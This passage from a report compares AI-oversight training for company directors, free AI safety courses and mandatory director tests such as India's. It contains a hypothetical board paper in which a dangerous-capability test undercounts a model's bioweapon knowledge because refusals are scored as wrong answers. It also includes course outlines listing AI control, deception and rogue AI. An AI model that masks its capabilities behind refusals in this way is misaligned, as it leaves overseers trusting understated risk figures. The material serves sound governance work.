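Courses for directors come closer to teaching them what to ask about a board paper. They focus on what a board has to approve, question or refuse, rather than on the audit plans and risk registers that staff handle. But most assume that the company is adopting AI, so they mainly teach directors to ask whether it is adopting it well.

### The NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate

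The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) is an American body with more than 24,000 members. In December 2025, it launched an AI certificate with Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College, which teaches information systems and public policy (NACD, 2025).

NACD's *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program* has ten online modules that take a total of 22 hours. Directors have up to six months to finish the modules, and then take a final exam. The program costs $3,995 for corporate members, $4,495 for individual members and $4,995 for everyone else, which includes two attempts at the exam.

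This is a certificate programme, because the exam follows a particular course. It is easy to confuse with the NACD Directorship Certification, which requires an exam and continuing education. That certification covers directors' work in general, so a director can be "NACD certified" without having studied AI. NACD lists both together among its credentials, and the AI certificate earns 22 credits towards the Directorship Certification.

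NACD describes the exam as showing "competency mastery of AI oversight", but its programme page has no exam blueprint or pass mark, so the modules are the best available guide to what the exam covers. The table compares them with the ten-subject checklist for catastrophic risk.

| Module | What directors learn | Checklist subjects it could include |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Program Overview | how the programme works | none |
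| 2. Enterprise Data Management Fundamentals for AI Enablement | why AI needs good data practices | none |
| 3. Aligning Data and AI Strategy in Digital Transformation | how AI fits into company-wide change | none |
| 4. Data-Driven Decision Making | using analytics in board decisions | none |
| 5. Demystifying AI | the basic technologies and their uses | loss of control |
| 6. Overview of Data and AI Infrastructure for Stakeholders | what systems and resources deployment needs | none |
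| 7. Role of the Data and AI Leader | overseeing the people who run data and AI | none |
| 8. Responsible AI Governance | accountability, transparency and fairness | incident reporting, outside review |
| 9. Securing AI | keeping AI systems safe and reliable | safeguards against misuse, security of model weights |
| 10. Putting the Pieces Together | turning the lessons into governance practices | none of its own |

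No module names catastrophic risk, though on a generous reading three could be counted as covering it. If every module takes the same time, those three add up to 6.6 hours, compared with 11 hours for modules 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, which are mostly about data and the people and systems that handle it. No module is an obvious place to cover capability thresholds, dangerous-capability evaluations, internal use of unreleased models or the decision to stop.

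Module titles alone are weak evidence, but the fuller descriptions support the same conclusion. In the launch announcement, NACD lists generative AI and large language models, the maturity of a company's data, responsible AI frameworks, the security of AI systems, digital infrastructure, and the changing role of data and AI leaders. It also says the course draws on the expertise behind an existing Carnegie Mellon programme for chief data and AI officers.

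According to Heinz College's *Chief Data and AI Officer Certificate Program*, that programme lasts seven months, costs $17,850 at the full rate and requires seven years of managerial experience. Two of its 18 modules have almost the same names as modules in the directors' version: "AI Foundations and Applications (Demystifying AI)" and "Responsible AI Governance – Policy and Implementation". Others are about making money from data and building an "AI factory". A single module covers security, risk management and data privacy. For the final project, teams write a data and AI strategy for a company and present it to a simulated group of executives.

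None of the 18 titles suggests catastrophic risk either. The directors' course seems designed from the viewpoint of an executive whose job is to get value from a company's data. That is reasonable for the board of a hospital or an insurer, which may be about to spend heavily on AI without knowing whether its records are good enough to support it. A lecturer on module 8 or 9 could still discuss biological weapons, but a nominating committee has no reason to assume so.

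### NACD's live course

NACD also runs a shorter live online course in three sessions. NACD's *A Director's Guide to AI* lists nine hours of teaching at "Basic" level, for people with at least a year's experience on a board. The February and March 2026 run cost $1,595, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Director Education Opportunities* (2026). Directors earn credits by attending, and NACD mentions no test.

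NACD says the autumn course centred on "board-level judgment" rather than technical detail. Directors discussed real cases and common mistakes, practised asking management better strategic questions, and learned to assess whether AI spending was producing measurable business value.

Courses that leave out technical detail suit most boards, but a frontier AI developer's board has to judge some of that detail, such as how testers got a low evaluation score.

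Some courses with similar names teach directors to use AI themselves. NACD's *Generative AI Tools for Directors* costs $295 and gives practice with tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Cooley. Columbia Business School's *Empowering the Board with AI*, a three-day course planned for April 2027, costs $8,400 and covers how AI can help directors challenge management and make better-informed decisions. "AI for boards" on a CV could therefore mean that someone learned to oversee AI or that they learned to summarise board papers with it. Using a model regularly probably still teaches directors something about its mistakes.

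### A certificate for the whole board

NACD's *AI Strategy and Governance* is a two-hour workshop that a whole board takes together, in person or online. NACD awards the certificate of completion to the organisation, which can cite it in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before voting on directors and other matters. The workshop's seven objectives, which would get about 17 minutes each if the time were split equally, include competitive strategy, ethics, disclosure and fiduciary duty (a director's legal duty to act in the company's interests).

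A good argument for training a board as a group is that it decides as a group. One objective is to agree on who oversees what. A two-hour session would be worthwhile if it revealed that the audit committee and the full board each thought the other was overseeing AI risk. A frontier developer needs this agreement as much as any other company, particularly if one committee reviews safety decisions and another reviews security.

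However, the certificate provides very little information about any one director. Suppose a board of nine takes the workshop in March, and three directors retire and are replaced in May. In the autumn, the company can still truthfully tell shareholders that its board completed the programme, although a third of the current members never attended. The three who left have no certificate in their own names to show another board.

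For the six who stayed, the certificate shows at most that they were present. NACD doesn't list a test, and a quiet director who understood nothing would share the award equally with one who asked good questions. This matters at a frontier developer, where the board needs at least one member who can recognise a weak safety argument. An investor can't tell from a collective certificate whether the board has such a member, or who it is.

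NACD acknowledges that the programme affirms "collective, not individual, governance readiness" and that the workshop adds to directors' own learning. But it also says that boards want to signal "credible, verifiable governance maturity" to investors, regulators and proxy advisers (firms that advise shareholders how to vote). An outsider can verify from the certificate only that a two-hour workshop took place.

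An investor who reads about an AI governance workshop in a proxy statement could ask for the date, a list of attendees and the materials. The materials may matter most because NACD's *AI Governance Education* also offers discussions tailored to a board's own priorities. A frontier developer's board could ask for a session on its safety framework, which would be far more useful than a general introduction. The company would then need to publish what the session covered, since "AI governance workshop" could describe either one.

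### Courses from other institutes and schools

The table adds the main alternatives. None of the public descriptions of these six courses mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk.

| Course | Length | Price | Assessment | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate | 22 hours | $3,995–4,995 | final exam | corporate directors |
| NACD live course | 9 hours | $1,595 | none listed | directors of companies and non-profits |
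| NACD board workshop | 2 hours | not listed | none listed | whole boards of companies and non-profits |
| INSEAD, AI for Boards | 4 days | 11,600, probably in euros | no exam listed | boards of companies, public bodies, non-profits and family firms |
| Australian Institute of Company Directors, AI Fluency for Directors Sprint | about 2 weeks | A$1,395 | optional project | non-executive directors and senior executives |
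| Diligent Institute, AI Ethics & Board Oversight | about 15 hours | $3,500 at launch in 2023 | exam, 70% to pass | directors and executives |

The business school INSEAD has a new AI course for boards, which requires at least a year of board experience and includes role-play and simulations. These exercises are a promising way to teach directors to challenge executives, because directors can practise on someone who is trying to avoid the question. According to INSEAD's *Steering board governance in an AI-driven world*, directors also study the "ethical, societal and regulatory risks" of AI, and data privacy, accountability and compliance as ways to keep the public's trust. Participants who complete the course receive a certificate.

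INSEAD also teaches directors to assess their organisation's "AI capabilities", meaning how well the organisation can use AI, including whether it has the right structure. The term could mislead someone searching for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm a model could help someone cause.

The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) offers its AI course with the University of Sydney and the consultancy Deloitte. AICD's *Stay ahead in today's tech-driven world* lists the course topics as the history and limits of AI, ways to find uses for it, and the data and staff needed to introduce it. Directors who complete an optional project earn a digital badge from the university. The University of Sydney's *AI Fluency for Directors Sprint* describes the project as a reflection on what they have learned and how it might apply to real situations. A director of a frontier developer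 who writes about a release decision would get the same badge as a director who writes about a booking system.

The stated length of the Australian course is hard to reconcile with its parts. The university lists 50 hours in total, including 4.5 hours of optional live sessions. University of Sydney's *AI Fluency Sprint Overview* (2026) recommends 30–60 minutes a day for two weeks for the general version of the course, or 14 hours at most. If the directors' version is similar, the project would have to take more than 30 hours to bring the total to 50. A director who skips the project has probably studied for less than 20 hours, so a committee should ask whether a candidate has the badge or only took the course.

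Institutes elsewhere offer shorter courses. In Britain, CGI UK&I, the chartered institute for governance professionals, runs a live online class on AI regulation for boards, which lasts under five hours and costs members from £340. The UK's Institute of Directors has published *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, a paper of questions for boards. *AI Governance Essentials* describes a one-day course from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, which costs members NZ$1,120, and *AI Governance For Boards* describes the institute's four-hour online course, which costs members NZ$310.

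Singapore's director institute offers AI governance as an elective in a longer directorship programme that it runs with Singapore Management University. The university says the module covers what generative AI means for business strategy, labour, the economy and talent, as well as compliance, risk and ethics. Labour and the economy are broader subjects than most of these courses cover, but they still concern the effects of companies adopting AI.

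The Diligent Institute, the education arm of the governance software company Diligent, offers an AI certificate programme that it calls a "certification". Directors complete four courses and must score at least 70% in the final exam, according to Diligent. The launch announcement lists one course on ethics and compliance, one on AI, one on combining the two, and one on governance and oversight (Diligent). The first course is mostly about company ethics programmes in general. Diligent Institute's *AI Ethics & Board Oversight Certification* gives bias and the loss of stakeholders' trust as its examples of key risks from AI.

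### What two law-firm lists include

Some law firms publish lists of courses for directors, which give a rough idea of what someone looking for training would find. Gibson Dunn's *Director Education Opportunities* (2026), updated in July, has 86 entries, and Cooley's list, updated in February, has 57.

| | Gibson Dunn | Cooley |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 86 | 57 |
| Entries that mention AI | 6 (7%) | 4 (7%) |
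| Entries that mention catastrophic, existential or frontier-model risk | 0 | 0 |

The word "frontier" appears once in Gibson Dunn's list, in an article title that calls AI "the new frontier for board oversight". That entry links to a set of NACD articles, not a course. In most of the other five entries, AI is one topic among several. NACD's certificate in cyber risk, for example, puts AI under "emerging topics" alongside 5G, cloud applications and quantum computing.

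*Digital and AI Transformation for Boards*, from the Swiss business school IMD, is the only course on both lists with AI in its title. It lasts two days and costs 6,600 Swiss francs, according to Cooley. Directors learn to judge digital opportunities and threats, including cybersecurity and ethics. Cooley also lists NACD's live course and its class on generative AI tools.

Both lists leave out the NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate, although it was on sale before either list was updated. Gibson Dunn also omits INSEAD's AI for Boards and NACD's live course, and neither firm includes the director institutes of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore or the United Kingdom. The 7% figure therefore probably understates how much AI training is available to directors. Adding the missing courses from the earlier table would raise the number that mention AI, but the number that mention catastrophic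 risk would still be zero.

Boards already have plenty of training on crises and risk. Gibson Dunn lists courses on crisis management, geopolitics and setting a company's risk appetite, and Cooley describes an NACD course on disruptive risks that uses financial crises and pandemics as examples. Course designers discuss disasters with directors but don't present AI as a possible cause of one.

### How much a course description can show

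Course descriptions are advertisements, written to attract as many directors as possible. A description could omit catastrophic risk even if the course covers it well, because the subject would seem remote to a director of a supermarket chain.

The speakers in Diligent Institute's *AI Ethics & Board Oversight Certification* include Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit known for its work on catastrophic risk from AI. Hendrycks probably talked about more than bias, but is one of 13 listed speakers. An equal share of the course's 15 hours would be a little over an hour, and readings, exercises and quizzes take up part of that time. Hendrycks was already listed at the launch in August 2023, and any recording from then would be too old to cover most of what frontier developers now do.

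Whether a program appears to cover AI can depend on which law firm's list describes it. Cooley and Gibson Dunn both list NACD's cyber-risk certificate, KPMG's webcasts and the Silicon Valley Directors Exchange's webinars, but only Gibson Dunn mentions AI in describing them. The firms chose different details and, for the webcasts and webinars, different sessions.

Course descriptions also contain mistakes. The Diligent Institute's page for its AI certificate says directors will understand "the pivotal role of human capital and culture", a benefit that seems to belong to another certificate it sells. An earlier version of the page congratulated people on completing its climate programme. Nobody seems to have checked this wording, so its details are weak evidence of what the course covers.

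Silence is still evidence, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that a third of AI courses for directors spend real time on catastrophic risk, that 60% of those mention it in their descriptions, and that no other course does. If a description doesn't mention it, the chance that the course covers it is

(1/3 × 0.4) / (1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3) = 1/6,

or about 17%, down from 33%. The starting figures are guesses, but the result is similar for other plausible ones. A silent description should make a committee doubtful without making it certain.

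Live courses are especially hard to judge from outside because the discussion differs from one class to the next. Directors who met in the autumn of 2026, for example, may well have talked about OpenAI's training pause even if it wasn't on the agenda. That conversation could be the most valuable part of a course, but a certificate could not show whether it had happened.

### Would general training be enough for a release decision?

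The providers have a reasonable case for what they teach, since most directors oversee companies that deploy AI rather than develop it. NACD also says its AI education helps board members "ask sharper questions" and evaluate management's approach. Those skills ought to carry over to any company, because a director who can spot an evasive answer about a factory should be able to spot one about an AI model.

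For example, executives at a frontier developer might ask the board to approve the release of a new model. According to their paper, the model scored 31% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, below the company's threshold of 60%. An outside laboratory repeated the test and got almost the same score. A competitor released a similar model last week.

A director with good general training would ask who ran the test and whether they report to the executive who wants the release. The director would also ask whether the company followed its own policy, who is accountable if something goes wrong, and what the plan is for an incident. At a badly run company, any of these questions could reveal a reason to delay the release. Suppose this company is well run and all the answers are good.

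The problem is how the company scored the test. The developer had trained the model to refuse requests about weapons, and the testers used the version that customers would get. The model refused half the questions, and the testers marked every refusal wrong. It got 62% of the other half right. If it knows as much about the questions it refused, its real score is above the threshold, and a user who gets around the refusals could extract that knowledge. The outside laboratory tested the same version and scored it the same way, so its agreement proves very little.

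A director with general training could still uncover this by asking "What could make this number too low?", which is a good question about any forecast or test. A candid head of evaluations would probably mention the refusals. But if the head of evaluations mentioned only the small number of test questions, the director would have no way of knowing that something more important was missing. A director who had studied dangerous-capability evaluations would ask about refusals directly.

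Recent events show the same division. A director could have learned from experience with backup generators or fire drills to ask when OpenAI had last tested its automatic shutdown, but would be unlikely to spot the gap that METR found in Anthropic's February risk report without knowing the subject.

The emphasis of these courses could also be a poor fit for a frontier developer's board. NACD's live course has "Value Creation" in its title, and the University of Sydney introduces its course by saying that executives need to stay ahead in the AI race. Many deployers may need that push, because their boards are slow to approve useful projects. But a frontier developer's executives already have strong reasons to move quickly, and its board is one of the few bodies that can make them wait. In the example, a director who had learned to ask whether the company was falling behind would give too much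 weight to the competitor's release last week.

According to Gibson Dunn, NACD's course on financial oversight teaches directors to read balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements, and explains why every director is expected to know the basics. An experienced director can question a finance chief without that knowledge, but may not notice when the answer doesn't match the accounts. Evaluation results play a similar role in a frontier AI developer's safety decisions, but the public descriptions of NACD's AI courses don't suggest that directors learn to read them.

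Not every director needs this skill. A board of nine could manage with two or three members who understand evaluations well, as long as the others listen to them. General AI training might help the others follow the discussion. A nominating committee could find those two or three by giving each candidate a one-page board paper like the one above and asking what is wrong with it. This would take half an hour and test a skill that none of these certificates clearly shows.

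## Courses that teach catastrophic AI risk

Free courses from non-profits, designed for people who want to work on AI safety, already teach much of what a director would need to question that biology score. The main providers are BlueDot Impact in London, the Center for AI Safety (an American non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks) and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. Their courses cover the dangers of advanced models at length but teach little about how a board works, which is roughly the reverse of the courses that director institutes sell.

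### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact started in 2022 and runs its courses online. Participants read for a few hours, then join a two-hour discussion with a small group, usually about eight people, and a facilitator who works in the field. They can finish in five or six days or spread the same material over as many weeks. Three of the courses are relevant to a frontier developer's board:

| Course | Hours | Main topics | Intended for |
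|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | what drives AI progress, how it could cause mass harm, possible defences | newcomers and experts from other fields |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | alignment, evaluations, interpretability, control of AI systems | researchers, engineers and people early in their careers |
| Frontier AI Governance | 40 | policy, international coordination, decisions by institutions | technical people, and professionals in fields such as policy and law |

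Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course. AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The course outline includes a unit on "pathways to harm", which offers four threats as options: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment of people, catastrophic pandemics, and the collapse of critical infrastructure. A participant could apparently finish the unit without taking the pandemics option, which lasts 45 minutes. A director who wanted more on biological weapons could take BlueDot's separate 30-hour biosecurity course, which includes attacks that AI makes easier.

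Admission is by application. BlueDot says it doesn't care about CVs, and only the technical course requires some knowledge of how developers train language models. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free two-hour course provides enough background, so a director with no technical training could prepare in an evening. However, in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, an applicant with a non-technical background describes missing out on a group and organising one to study the same curriculum.

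BlueDot doesn't give participant numbers for each course. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* says the organization has trained 12,000 people in all, but a July 2026 summary put the total at just over 5,000 "professionals". The larger figure may include people who took only a short self-paced course.

### The Center for AI Safety and CeSIA

The Center for AI Safety built its course around a textbook that anyone can read online, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024). The book covers catastrophic risks, the basics of AI, the safety of individual systems, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, collective action and governance. Readers need no technical knowledge.

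The full course has nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by a four-week project, at around five hours a week, or 65 hours in total. It is for students and professionals, particularly those who might move into the field (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*). The Center had taught more than 500 students this way by June 2025 (Smith, 2025, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*). Another round, which the Center advertised to political scientists, ran from November 2025 to February 2026. In October 2026 the Center launched a shorter course on Coursera, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a free introduction. It has three modules and uses an abridged, updated version of the book.

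The chapter on safety engineering may be the most useful for directors because it deals with rare, very large losses. One section covers "nines of reliability", a way of describing how often something works. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts to misuse a model has two nines, and one that blocks 99.9% has three. Out of 10,000 attempts, the extra nine reduces the number that get through from 100 to ten. Another section covers tail events, which are rare outcomes that can do more harm than all the ordinary failures combined.

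CeSIA publishes a free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, and leaves most of the teaching to others. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists university classes, reading groups and residential bootcamps that have used the book. A common format is an eight-week programme with an optional four-week project. The largest group had 236 participants from more than 30 countries. Master's students at the French universities ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay had seven two-hour sessions and a project. One bootcamp concentrated on governance. Each course's organisers decide whom to admit.

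### What the courses cover

The table applies the ten-subject checklist to BlueDot's three courses and the Center's textbook. It includes only subjects that appear in their outlines, except for two entries and part of a third, which come from a participant's notes on the 2025 version of BlueDot's technical course, *Technical AI Safety*.

| Subject | BlueDot | Center for AI Safety textbook |
|---|---|---|
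| 1. Threat models | pathways to harm | malicious use, rogue AI, organisational risks |
| 2. Capability thresholds | Anthropic's safety framework (2025 notes) | none named |
| 3. Dangerous-capability evaluations | evaluations and red-teaming | monitoring, in part |
| 4. Loss of control | alignment, AI control, deception (2025 notes) | rogue AI, alignment |
| 5. Safeguards against misuse | constraining dangerous capabilities | robustness to attacks |
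| 6. Security of model weights | none named | none named |
| 7. Internal use | AI speeding up AI progress, in part | none named |
| 8. Incident reporting | none named | why accidents happen, in part |
| 9. Outside review | METR's third-party evaluations (2025 notes) | none named |
| 10. The decision to stop | preventing dangerous training | corporate governance, in part |

Even with their gaps, these courses cover catastrophic risk far more than any of the professional exams does. The AIGP probably has two or three questions that plausibly mention it, and the ISACA and PECB exams have none. BlueDot's technical course alone has 30 hours on why models might cause serious harm and how developers try to prevent it.

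The material on evaluations matters most for a release decision. According to the participant's notes, the 2025 course taught how to design tests that measure a model's worst behaviour, and why a model's capabilities and risks need separate assessment. A director who understood this would probably ask whether the testers in the biology example had used the version of the model that refuses questions.

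The course outlines are short, so the readings may still cover the missing subjects, but a director can't count on learning about stolen model weights or reporting deadlines from these courses. BlueDot's strategy course spends 30 minutes on preventing dangerous training. It treats this as a problem for society, which is much broader than the question of how a company's own directors could stop a training run in the middle of the night.

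### What a director would still lack

BlueDot Impact says its *Frontier AI Governance* is "not a course on corporate compliance" or on companies' internal rules for using AI. None of the course outlines mentions fiduciary duty, board committees or questioning executives. The Center's eight-chapter textbook has only one section on corporate governance and one on law.

If the board paper with the misleading biology score arrived on a Friday for a Monday vote, a director who had taken BlueDot's technical course might find the flaw before the vote. The director would then need to get the vote postponed, find out which committee should have caught the problem, hire an evaluator who doesn't report to the executives, and have any objection recorded in the minutes. An experienced director would know how to do all this but might not have noticed the flaw.

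The discussion groups give some practice at arguing, and BlueDot tells governance course participants to come ready to "defend and revise" their views. But arguing with seven other volunteers is easier than challenging a chief executive who knows more about the model, controls the information and wants an answer that day. INSEAD's role-play is probably better preparation for that.

Courses on catastrophic AI risk complement training for directors fairly well. BlueDot's strategy and technical courses take 55 hours and the NACD and Carnegie Mellon certificate takes 22, so a newly appointed director could finish all three within a few months. However, much of the NACD course is about corporate data and would be of little use here, so it would make more sense to pair BlueDot's courses with a general course on directors' duties.

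### What the certificates attest

All of these are certificates of completion. BlueDot Impact puts each of its certificates on a page that the holder can share, so a nominating committee can at least confirm that it is real. To earn one for the *AI Governance Fast-Track*, a 2025 version of BlueDot's governance course, participants had to attend all five discussions and do the independent study. BlueDot doesn't mention an exam for that course or for its current ones.

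The date on a BlueDot certificate matters because the length of the governance course keeps changing. In early 2025, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* took about 60 hours over 12 weeks, including a four-week project, and the fast-track version took 15 hours. By July 2026 the course was 25 hours long, and it is now 40.

CeSIA's usual conditions are stricter. Participants must attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the textbook, take an active part in discussions and submit a final project or equivalent. The attendance rule allows one missed session in an eight-week course. However, each course provider sets its own conditions, and CeSIA offers to add its name to their certificates, so certificates that carry its name may represent different amounts of work.

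The Center for AI Safety also awards its certificate on completion, according to Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*. The review questions in its textbook are only for self-study, since readers can reveal the answers with a click.

A project can be good evidence if the committee reads it. Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* presents the best ones from 2025, including a mathematical method under adversarial attack, a way of rating how far to trust benchmark scores, and a proposal for empowering company insiders to ensure safety. The benchmark project would be very relevant to a board seat, and the mathematical one much less so. An AI model can now write most of a respectable project, so the committee should also ask the candidate to defend it in person.

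### Evidence that people learn

None of the three organisations appears to have published an evaluation of what its participants learn. The figures that they and similar groups publish cover participants' careers and satisfaction.

In March 2026, BlueDot Impact advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. This is weak evidence of good teaching. BlueDot chooses motivated applicants, introduces promising ones to employers and gives some of them grants, so a quarter might have found such jobs even if the readings had been poor. BlueDot also doesn't say which jobs count as impactful or how many similar people find one without the course.

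*Better Futures Fellowship*, a page for a new nine-week programme, reports an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of 10 across 11 rounds of AI safety courses, which took more than 1,000 participants from 2,361 applicants. The score shows that participants enjoyed the courses, but not whether they learned to spot a bad evaluation, and those who dropped out may not have answered the survey.

BlueDot could run a proper test of its course without much difficulty. It already turns some applicants away, so it could admit borderline applicants at random and, two months later, give those it admitted and those it rejected the same flawed board paper. If the people who took the course found the flaw much more often, a nominating committee would have a good reason to value the certificate.

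### Whether the courses are neutral

Critics usually say that courses like these teach one school of thought, which holds that advanced AI may soon threaten humanity and that preventing this is among the most important things a person can do. Other researchers think such scenarios are too speculative or distract from harms AI already causes. People in the AI safety field have also complained that much of its introductory material is written for readers who are already open to the idea of existential risk.

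The way the organisers recruit gives some support to this. BlueDot addresses its strategy course to people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan" and want to change that. Someone who thinks the developers are handling the risks well would probably not apply, and the discussions would be worse without them.

The courses also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members prioritise AI risk. The movement's website has listed BlueDot Impact's self-paced *AI Governance Course* as a way to get more involved in effective altruism. It lists ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026* under both "Building effective altruism" and AI safety. This course is part of a programme for local groups that teaches from CeSIA's Atlas and receives funding from Lightspeed Grants. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million but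 doesn't name its donors on its course pages.

The Center for AI Safety campaigns as well as teaches. Its *Field Building Projects* describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy. In October, Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives to get creators and the music industry to speak publicly about AI safety. Hendrycks was advising xAI, a frontier developer, and Scale AI when Edson advertised the course in 2025. BlueDot helps participants find jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A provider that depends on these companies to hire its graduates has a reason to criticize them less.

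Neither BlueDot nor the Center seems to have answered the criticism directly, but their course descriptions suggest possible replies. BlueDot says its strategy course considers good outcomes as well as bad ones. The Center says its textbook uses established ideas from engineering, economics and other fields to provide "multiple lenses", and covers the trade-offs between centralised and decentralised access to powerful AI. In 2025 it gave an honourable mention to a project on whether AI systems reason at all, so participants can at least take up the sceptics' questions.

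The criticism is strongest on matters of judgment, such as how likely a catastrophe is or whether governments should slow AI down. A board would be badly served if all its members had learned the same answer to those questions. The criticism is much weaker on how evaluations work. A test that counts refusals as wrong answers will understate what a model knows, however likely a director thinks a catastrophe is.

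### Versions for leaders

BlueDot does not appear to offer a version for directors or senior executives. The closest thing is someone else's adaptation of its strategy course, a private series for American state and local officials that Abdullahi describes in *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*. The series had five 90-minute sessions, each with two hours of preparation, for a total of 17.5 hours, compared with 25 for the original.

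The adaptation shows that tailoring this material to busy people can shift it away from catastrophic risk. Abdullahi promised to turn existential risks into practical policy, but the announcement lists job losses that shrink tax revenue, state bills, rules for agencies and their suppliers, and cyberattacks on city systems. It leaves out pandemics and the concentration of power. These choices suit a city official, but a version for company directors could similarly narrow to vendor contracts and productivity, and end up resembling the courses that director institutes already sell.

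A frontier developer's board could instead commission its own course. CeSIA openly publishes its textbook and guides for discussion leaders, and offers to help design a custom curriculum. For example, nine directors could spend six evenings on threat models, evaluations and loss of control. An outside evaluator could lead the discussion, and a company lawyer could explain what the board can do. The directors could then go through their company's confidential test results, which they couldn't share with strangers in a BlueDot group.

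## Rules that already require directors to pass a test or take a course

The courses and exams described so far are voluntary. Some stock exchanges and governments require directors of ordinary companies to take a course or pass a test. None of these rules is about AI, but they give lawmakers several examples to copy or avoid. The table also includes a French scheme for a different job, because a regulator approves the certifiers in that scheme.

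| Rule | What it demands | Who sets the content | Who teaches, tests or judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, independent directors | pass a test | the government | a government institute |
| Malaysia, listed companies | attend a named programme | the stock exchange | the directors' institute |
| Singapore, listed companies | attend prescribed training | the stock exchange | several recognised providers |
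| Hong Kong, listed companies | complete a number of hours | the stock exchange lists topics | any suitable provider |
| United States, section 407 | disclose whether the board has an expert | the securities regulator defines "expert" | the company's own board |
| Euro area, large banks | satisfy the supervisor | EU law and the supervisor | the supervisor |
| France, data protection officers | pass an exam, for those who want the certificate | the data protection authority | certifiers it has approved |

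### India's test for independent directors

Independent directors, who have no executive role or close ties to the company, must fill at least a third of the seats on an Indian listed company's board, according to Business Standard's *Wanted, a fit and proper director* (2026). Since December 2019, they have had to join a national databank and then, unless exempt, pass an online test. The government's rules name company law, securities law and basic accountancy as subjects. The Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs writes the study material and runs the test, according to *Duties of the institute* from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India.

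Candidates can take the test online at home or in the office, under remote supervision, according to the Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs' *Online Proficiency Self-Assessment Test*. The questions come from 42 optional online lessons. The Independent Director's Databank's *FAQ* states that the government has set no expiry date for the certificate, so a director who passed in 2020 does not have to retake the test.

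The government has relaxed the rule several times. ICAI's *Compliances required by a person eligible and willing to be appointed* gives the amendments:

| | December 2019 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 60% | 50% |
| Time allowed after registering | 1 year | 2 years, plus a third for a fee of 1,000 rupees |
| Experience that exempts a director | 10 years as a director or senior executive of a listed or larger public company | 3 years, in a wider range of companies and government posts |
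| Exempt professions | none | lawyers, accountants and company secretaries with 10 years' standing |
| Attempts | unlimited | unlimited |

The third year was added in June 2022 because many directors had not passed within two, according to Independent Director's Databank (2022). A person who also fails in the third year loses their place in the databank but can apply again.

Passing by guesswork alone would take far too long in practice, although the magazine Moneylife objected that unlimited attempts would eventually let anyone do it. If the test had 50 questions with four options each, someone who guessed every answer would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching 50% on each attempt, and Independent Director's Databank's *Self-Assessment Test* requires a one-day gap between attempts. Unlimited attempts are much more useful to people who know a little. A candidate with a 40% chance of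 getting each question right would have about a 10% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 64% chance of passing within ten.

Employers complained more about the questions than the pass mark. In November 2020 Khosla, the director general of the Bombay Chamber, a business association, asked the government for changes in *Representation Letter on ID Data Bank* (Khosla, 2020). Khosla complained that the test included questions about which forms a company has to file and what the filing fees are, arguing that this is the company secretary's job and that a director needs judgment. Khosla also warned that the test would put off experts in fields such as insurance and pharmaceuticals, who may know a lot about the business and little about filing. A frontier developer would face the same problem if biosecurity specialists had to sit a general exam on company law.

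Thakur (2021) points out in *Independent Directors and Qualifying Test* that the test also doesn't apply to executives and other non-independent directors, who may hold half of a board's seats or more. Thakur also found no clear answer to what happens when a sitting director fails. The rule removes the director's name from the databank but doesn't specify whether the director must leave the board, whether anyone faces a penalty, or what the company has to do.

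Khosla also argued that because the Companies Act says a company "may" choose independent directors from the databank, the government could not make this a duty through rules under the act. The government kept the duty, but a similar argument has arisen over a bill now before India's parliament. The bill would let the Ministry of Corporate Affairs set "fit and proper" criteria for directors, and a joint parliamentary committee has objected that this hands too much of the legislature's work to the ministry, Business Standard reports. A lawmaker who wants directors to hold a credential would do well to put the duty in the statute and leave only the details to a regulator.

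### Did India's test drive directors away?

Before the test began, a governance adviser quoted in Business Standard's *Online test for independent directors may be counterproductive, say experts* predicted that it could become a box-ticking exercise and that many directors would refuse to take it. About 170 independent directors of listed companies resigned within two months in early 2020, according to a press report that Khosla attached to the letter. The letter says they resigned because they did not want to comply with the new requirements. But in the press report, some of the 170 gave lack of time to study as only one of their reasons, and an executive also mentioned age and new legal provisions.

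The test doesn't explain the timing of the departures very well either. Business Today's *Freeing Company Boards* counted 826 departures between April and September 2019, against 922 in the whole previous financial year. Departures were already running at almost twice the previous year's rate before the government issued the rule in October 2019.

Resignations stayed high in 2020. Independent Director's Databank (2020) reported about 1,344 that year, 45% more than in 2019. It said that directors mostly gave personal reasons, and it also mentioned fear of legal liability, but not the test. The databank's institute runs the test and has an interest in the test's reputation, and directors who dislike exams may prefer to write "personal reasons" in a resignation letter. A later newsletter, Independent Director's Databank (2026), gives only 265 mid-term exits for 2019, so the two sources evidently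 count different things. In the later series, exits reached 393 in 2024 and 510 by mid-December 2025, long after the test had become routine.

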